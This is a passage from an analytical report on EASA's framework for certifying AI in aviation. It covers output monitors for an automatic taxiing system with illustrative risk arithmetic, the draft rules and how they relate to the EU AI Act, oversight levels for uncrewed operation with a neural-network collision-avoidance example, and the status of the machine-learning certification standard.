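Making the monitor independent would also take careful work. In EASA's example, one navigation database supplies airport maps to both the system and the pilots. If the map is out of date, the system could plan a wrong route that neither a monitor using the same map nor the pilot confirming the route would detect. The pilots are responsible for checking that the map is current and for knowing about temporary notices, such as one closing a taxiway. This procedural check is useful, but it relies on the pilots, whom the monitor is supposed to back up.

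Boeing (2025) describes a "digital taxi" technology that might help. It combines information from aircraft, ground vehicles and airspace controls into one set of taxi instructions in text and graphics, which Boeing's automatic taxiing technology uses as an input. A written instruction removes the risk of mishearing a spoken one. If the system also processed the spoken clearance, a monitor could compare the two, but it would not detect a mistake that was in both.

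### How much a monitor can reduce the risk

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the taxiing system produces a dangerous output in 1 of every 1,000 operations, the monitor catches 99% of these outputs, and the backup fails once in every 10,000 uses. Suppose too that every dangerous output ends badly unless both the monitor and the backup work.

In 100,000 operations there would be about 100 dangerous outputs. The monitor would miss one of them, and the backup would almost never fail on the other 99. This would leave about 1 unhandled dangerous output per 100,000 operations, a hundredfold reduction.

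This assumes that the monitor is no more likely to fail when the network does. If 10% of the dangerous outputs occurred in conditions that also prevent the monitor from detecting them, such as heavy rain that affects both the cameras and the distance sensor, the monitor would miss those 10 of the 100 dangerous outputs and about 1 of the other 90. About 1 operation in 9,000 would then have an undetected dangerous output.

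In general, the probability of a bad outcome is

P = p × [b + (1 − b)(1 − c) + (1 − b) × c × f]

where p is the probability of a dangerous output, b is the share of those outputs that occur when the monitor is blind, c is the share of the rest that it catches, and f is the probability that the backup fails. The three terms in the brackets cover blindness, ordinary misses and backup failures.

| Dangerous outputs that occur when the monitor is blind | Bad outcomes if it catches 99% of the rest | Bad outcomes if it catches 99.9% of the rest |
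|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 910,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 9,900 |

Cutting the monitor's ordinary misses by a factor of ten makes the system about nine times as safe if there is no shared blindness, but makes almost no difference if there is 10% shared blindness. In that case, the applicant would do better to give the monitor a different type of sensor or to forbid automatic taxiing in the conditions that blind it.

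The applicant would struggle to show from operations alone that the shared blindness is small. To conclude with 95% confidence that it is below 1%, the applicant would need about 300 independent dangerous outputs, none of which occurred while the monitor was blind. At one dangerous output per 1,000 operations, that would take around 300,000 operations. Simulation could produce these outputs much faster, but only if it reproduced the conditions that affect both sensors. Service records would help less than they seem to, because they readily show the dangerous outputs the monitor caught but may omit those it missed.

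False alarms also add some risk. If the monitor stopped the aircraft without cause once in 100 operations, and the backup failed as often as before, false alarms would lead to about one bad outcome per million operations. That is about a tenth of the risk from missed errors (1 in 100,000), but about ten times the risk from backup failures after genuine alarms. Frequent false alarms might also lead pilots to distrust the monitor.

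### Two difficulties in EASA's wording

EASA's overview extends mitigation to human factors objectives, but SRM-01 does not. An applicant should follow SRM-01, because that is the objective it has to satisfy. SRM-01 would still cover explanations for pilots, because it keeps the older, broader sense of explainability.

A practical argument also supports the narrower reading. EASA warns that a person may leave a task undone because they believe the AI is doing it. Suppose a pilot disconnects the taxiing system to avoid a vehicle and then assumes that it will still stop at the runway line. The AI has produced no wrong output, so a monitor that checks only its output would detect nothing. A monitor that tracks the aircraft's position could catch the mistake no matter who was steering, but it wouldn't remove the confusion that caused it. The applicant would still need to fix the alerts, the controls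 or the training.

The other difficulty is that EASA says mitigation should minimise the probability that the AI/ML constituent produces "unintended or unexplainable outputs". An output monitor cannot do that, because it acts only after the output exists. The wording might fit if the monitor counted as part of the constituent, since a blocked output would then never leave it. But EASA may require the mitigation to be independent of the constituent, which would make little sense if the monitor were part of it.

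More accurately, mitigation reduces the probability that a bad output causes harm. Some safeguards do fit EASA's wording. For example, an input check can prevent a bad output by stopping the network from running in fog that its training data never covered. But EASA already asks for input monitoring under AI assurance, along with checks on outputs and the system's confidence in them. An applicant should therefore be wary of counting the same monitor twice, once to meet those objectives and again to compensate for not meeting others. The fourth block adds to AI assurance when it provides a more independent check or a backup that can take over.

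### Can a monitor recognise a wrong answer?

A sceptic might object that a monitor needs the right answer to detect a wrong one. If conventional software could locate all the vehicles, Boeing would not need a network to do it. A second network used as the monitor would need the same kind of assurance as the first.

The usual reply is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it, which is convincing for the taxi route. Planning a good route through a busy airport may be complicated, but checking one mostly means confirming that its segments connect, are open and wide enough for the aircraft, and match the clearance. Conventional software can do this if its map and its copy of the clearance are correct.

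EASA accepts a similar principle for AI tools that approved organisations use in their work. Such a tool may not need qualification (formal evidence that it is fit for its purpose) if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. But a taxiing monitor has seconds to check an output, whereas an engineer checking a tool's output may have days.

The argument for using a monitor is weaker for perception. When the network detects a vehicle, the monitor can look for a solid object at that position. But if the network detects nothing, the monitor has to search the whole path for anything it may have missed, which is close to the network's original task.

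Even so, the monitor can have a simpler task than the taxiing system. The taxiing system must distinguish a parked truck from one about to move, because it may have to stop, follow or go around. The monitor only has to detect whether anything solid lies within stopping distance. A distance sensor and conventional software may be able to do that without identifying the object.

A monitor that checks only for solid objects in the aircraft's path may also stop the aircraft for spray or harmless debris. Making it less sensitive would reduce these stops but increase the chance of missing a person or a low tow bar. The monitor would also miss other dangers, such as a misread marking or an aircraft approaching fast from the side. Each of these needs its own check, and some may be nearly as hard to build as the function they protect.

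## The blocks in draft rules and in automation without direct supervision

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which cooperate with them. Almost seven months later, the agency addressed Level 3 systems, whose human supervisor is remote or absent, in Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper.

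### How the guidance becomes law

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in Chapter III, Section 2. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that new aviation rules on AI safety components must take those requirements into account. In response, EASA wrote the NPA as a set of "detailed specifications" that apply across aviation.

The NPA is part of rulemaking task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base it on Issue 02 and divide it into four parts: a general framework, accompanying means of compliance and guidance, changes to the rules for the domains named in Article 108, and changes for other domains such as aerodromes. EASA lists 17 regulations or regulatory frameworks that it intends to amend.

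The first NPA covers the general framework, and a second will connect it to the rules for each domain. Until then, the domain rules do not require applicants to meet the specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA planned the second NPA for 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Ryan (2026) reported on 10 September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that comments on the first NPA had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second NPA.

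### What became of each block

The table draws on EASA's comments in Halldale's trade article about the NPA, *Navigating the Runway*, and on the specification numbers in 120magl's blog post *Christmas Challenge*. The last column lists the AI Act articles on the same subjects.

| Block in Issue 02 | Counterpart in the draft rules | Related AI Act articles |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness analysis | Classification, operational domain and risk assessment (DS.AI.130) | 9 (risk management), 15 (cybersecurity) |
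| AI assurance | Learning assurance, data quality, traceable records, monitoring in service | 10 (data), 11 (documentation), 12 (records), 15 (accuracy and robustness) |
| Human factors for AI | Human-centred design (DS.AI.170), operational explainability | 13 (transparency), 14 (human oversight) |
| AI safety risk mitigation | Safety risk mitigation, as one element of the framework | 9 (risk management) |

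The first three blocks have clear counterparts. An applicant must still complete the risk assessment before requesting authorisation and then keep it up to date in service. EASA also kept its initial cap on criticality and its ban on learning in operation. Developers must train updates offline and introduce them through a documented change process.

Ethics remains in the draft too, but the AI Act supports some of Issue 02's ethics objectives better than others. Article 10 covers bias in data. Overreliance fits well among the human factors duties because it is covered by Article 14, under which the people overseeing a system should stay aware of automation bias. The closest match for telling people that they are dealing with AI is Article 50, which is outside Section 2. Section 2 has no article on an AI system's environmental impact or on the loss of human skills, and EASA mentioned neither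 in its comments to Halldale, which stressed bias, fairness and personal data. Of the ethics objectives, these two are therefore the most likely to remain guidance only.

The fourth block, safety risk mitigation, has the least certain position. EASA includes it in the framework, but Ryan lists only AI assurance, human factors and ethics among the general standards. Article 9 provides a legal basis for it, because it requires measures against risks that a provider cannot eliminate and a judgement that the residual risk is acceptable. But Article 9 uses "residual risk" more broadly than Issue 02 does, to mean whatever risk is left after the provider's measures, not only the risk from partly met objectives. A rule based on the broader meaning could require mitigation even from an applicant who had met every objective.

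### Responses from pilots and industry

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers. It warned against rules that might give AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. That objection would apply to much of Level 2 and to Boeing's taxiing system.

The association also considers "black box" systems unsuitable for such uses, which conflicts with the reasoning behind the fourth block. If EASA accepted this view, an applicant could no longer use a monitor to compensate for missing explainability. The association's demands on data go further than the blocks. It wants collective consent for any use of pilots' data, a ban on using the data to punish them, and payment when a company profits from the data.

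The training company CAE described the draft more favourably, as a framework that sets safety expectations without prescribing a technology. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, advised training organisations to concentrate on Level 1 for now. According to Mitchell, EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and expects Level 3B approvals in 2050. If those dates hold, the Level 3 guidance will go many years without an approved system to test it on.

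The FAA's approach gives manufacturers a working alternative to compare with EASA's. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes EASA as putting standards first and the FAA as putting applications first. Its example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins described the network, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on a method of compliance for that project without waiting for a general framework. However, Collins deliberately chose an advisory function at DAL D, so the agreement offers little guidance on approving a network that flies the aircraft.

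### Proposed Issue 03

EASA (2026) describes Proposed Issue 03 as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. The agency published it on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. On 5 December, EASA's consultation page still had only the proposed version.

Besides Level 3, the new issue adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. A symbolic system draws conclusions from an explicit knowledge base. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters, EASA distinguishes such systems from ordinary rule-based software because the reasoning engine makes inferences that no programmer wrote out. Large language models are also in scope, according to the summary, under strict limits on criticality.

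The wider scope changes the assurance objectives. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) compares several of them with Issue 02. EASA has renumbered the objectives by technology and development phase and split the one on generalisation in two. An applicant must address generalisation in advance, for example with a theoretical bound, and then verify it in the trained model. This separation would help a project like the landing system, because its developers could address the second objective by testing on unfamiliar runways, although the first would remain difficult.

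Another idea in mefby's summary that was not in Issue 02 is a credit for "net safety benefit". If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, EASA may lower its required assurance level by one step. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or go below a set floor, and a dedicated board would judge each case. The idea makes sense for a system that prevents more accidents than it causes, but the applicant has to demonstrate the benefit before the system has much service history. EASA also proposes "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside normal operations to gather data. This data can show what the system would have done, but not how the rest of the flight would have gone if it had been in control.

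Mefby says the third block is now called "human-centred design", the same phrase that 120magl reports from the draft rules. The fourth block keeps its name, but the summary describes its purpose differently, as managing the dangers of advanced automation with little or no direct human oversight.

### Remote and delegated oversight

Mefby describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. Under remote oversight (Level 3A), a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight (Level 3B), an independent "operational oversight system" does the monitoring that a human would otherwise do. Both are meant to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act.

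Remote oversight can plausibly satisfy Article 14 if the person has enough time and information to act. Delegated oversight is much harder to reconcile with the article, which requires that natural persons be able to oversee a system while it is in use. Article 108 leaves some room, because aviation rules must take this requirement into account but need not copy it. In Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, which predates Issue 03, EASA's Guillaume Soudain said no level would fully escape human oversight, because people must oversee the design phase at every level. But design oversight ends before the flight, and Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system during it.

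### A Level 3 example: avoiding a collision without a pilot

Collision avoidance on an uncrewed aircraft shows the effect of having no supervising pilot. The example below is hypothetical but based on a system that Christensen and colleagues built at the German Aerospace Center.

Their horizontal system is a simplified, open-source relative of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It takes the other aircraft's range, bearing and heading, the time until the two are closest, and its own previous advice. It advises either no action or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The tables for ACAS Xu are too large for current aircraft computers, so neural networks compress a precalculated table of answers, as in the system Werner and colleagues used.

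The networks make some mistakes, which Christensen and colleagues remove with a "safety net":

1. They train 40 small networks on every entry in the table, 53,792 for each network.
2. They compare each network's answer with the table at every entry.
3. They store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong.
4. In operation, the system looks for a stored correction first and uses the network only if there is none.

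The networks gave the right answer for 99.65% of entries, so the whole system needs about 7,500 corrections. The networks and corrections together take up 4.76 MiB, compared with at least 4 GiB for a table-based version of the full system. The combination matches the table at every entry, so there is no generalisation gap on that grid of inputs. Real inputs fall between the grid points, and the system rounds them to the nearest one. Each angle has 41 evenly spaced values, so the rounding can shift a bearing by up to 4.5°. The simplified version also fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, so it demonstrates the method but is not ready for approval.

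If an applicant solved those problems and met every assurance and explainability objective, little would be left to mitigate under SRM-01, the test in Issue 02 for whether a system needs extra protection. That could be acceptable at Level 1, because in the published concept of operations the pilot checks whether each turn is safe before making it. The table covers only one other aircraft and contains no masts, hills or storms, so on an uncrewed aircraft that turns by itself, something else has to make that check.

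| What the pilot did | With remote oversight (3A) | With delegated oversight (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked that the turn was safe | Onboard software, as there may be no time to ask | The oversight system, using terrain and traffic data |
| Noticed unsuitable conditions | The system alerts the operator | The oversight system checks the sensors and the ODD |
| Chose another manoeuvre | The operator if time allows, otherwise a preset response | A preset response |
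| Decided whether to continue the flight | The operator | The oversight system, following rules set in advance |

The main weakness of remote oversight is lack of time. The standards for the full system require it to detect head-on traffic at 14 nautical miles and consider closing speeds of up to 1,200 knots. At that speed, the aircraft would meet 42 seconds after detection. In that time, the operator would have to receive the alert, understand the situation and send a command over a radio link that may fail. Even at Level 3A, then, an automatic check has to protect the aircraft in the final moments, while the operator is more useful for slower decisions such as whether to divert.

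The operator may also be busy with another aircraft. If alerts are independent, the chance that a second aircraft raises one while the operator is handling the first is

P = 1 − e^(−(n − 1)rt)

where n is the number of aircraft, r is the number of alerts per aircraft per hour, and t is the time in hours that each alert takes. Assume one alert per aircraft every ten hours and two minutes to handle it. The chance is then about 6% with 20 aircraft and 28% with 100. A storm or a loss of satellite navigation would be worse than these figures suggest, because it could trigger many alerts at once.

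Delegated oversight removes the delay but requires a machine that can detect what a pilot would have noticed. The published concept of operations assumes that every aircraft nearby broadcasts its position by radio. The avoidance system cannot detect an aircraft that does not, and neither can an oversight system that relies on the same broadcasts. A camera or radar would give the oversight system an independent way to detect aircraft, but recognising them in camera images may require another neural network, which would have its own assurance problems.

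The oversight system would also have to be about as good as the pilot it replaces, since EASA wants the risk to be no higher than with an equivalent conventional system. Suppose one turn in 1,000 would be unsafe for a reason missing from the table, and an onboard pilot would catch 95% of these. To show with 95% confidence that the oversight system does as well, the applicant would need it to catch 59 independent unsafe turns without a miss. Collecting that many in service would take around 59,000 encounters, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulation.

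### Does the fourth block still only fill gaps?

The usual argument for a monitor is that it compensates for a component that engineers can assure only weakly. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) traces this argument to Bloomfield and Rushby. But in the collision example, the networks match their table perfectly, and the aircraft still needs an oversight system because nobody is there to question the table's advice. If mefby's account of Issue 03 is right, the fourth block is now part of the main safety argument at Level 3.

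At Level 3, the safety assessment should therefore specify the oversight system from the start, before the applicant knows which objectives will remain unmet. It should set the system's assurance level according to what would happen if the system failed. Since a failure could lead to a mid-air collision, that level would probably be very high. The avoidance networks might need a high level too, which could put them outside EASA's initial limits.

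The fourth block's new purpose leaves its role at Levels 1 and 2 unclear. If the block dealt only with advanced automation, an applicant with an unexplainable Level 1 system would lose the route that Issue 02 provides. EASA's comments on the draft rules suggest that the route survives in those rules, since they cover only the lower levels and include safety risk mitigation. EASA may therefore use one name for two tasks: compensating for weak evidence and replacing an absent supervisor. Separate objectives for each task in the final Issue 03 would help applicants.

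The boundary with the third block is also less clear. A remote operator needs good alerts, a manageable workload and practice in taking over, all of which are human factors. An automatic check that acts before the operator can respond fits better in the fourth block. The applicant would have to design the check and the operator's tasks together, because what the operator can realistically do depends on how much extra time the check provides.

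### Four themes in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators

In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA divided its framework differently, into four themes: AI assurance; transparency and explainability; human oversight and human factors; and ethics and societal acceptance. The building blocks split explainability between engineers and end users, but here it is a single theme again. Ethics has its own theme instead of belonging to the trustworthiness analysis, and safety risk mitigation no longer has a separate heading.

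In the same paper, EASA presents Proposed Issue 03 as a further step in developing the framework, and mefby's summary of that issue still has four blocks, so EASA does not appear to have abandoned them. EASA wrote the paper to give other authorities common terms and questions, and told them they need not copy its model. A list of subjects suits that purpose better than a sequence of work for applicants.

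The paper shows that EASA can explain its approach without the fourth block, which suggests that this block is less settled than the others. The questions it suggests to regulators about Level 3, advanced automation, include who remains responsible for a decision, but it does not answer this.

### The machine-learning standard

Applicants will need agreed methods for meeting the rules, and many should come from ED-324/ARP6983, a joint standard from the European body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it the first international standard on industrial best practice for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

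The standard is late. The joint committee began work in 2019 and released a draft for consultation in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. As of 27 October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft and gave 31 December 2026 as the new target.

Publishing the standard would help applicants with learning assurance at Levels 1 and 2, but much less with the additions in Issue 03. The standard covers machine learning, so symbolic AI will need other methods. The committee plans a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, along with supporting information and use cases, all due by 30 June 2027. Its reports on human factors and information security are also still drafts, and it has listed no planned document on delegated oversight.
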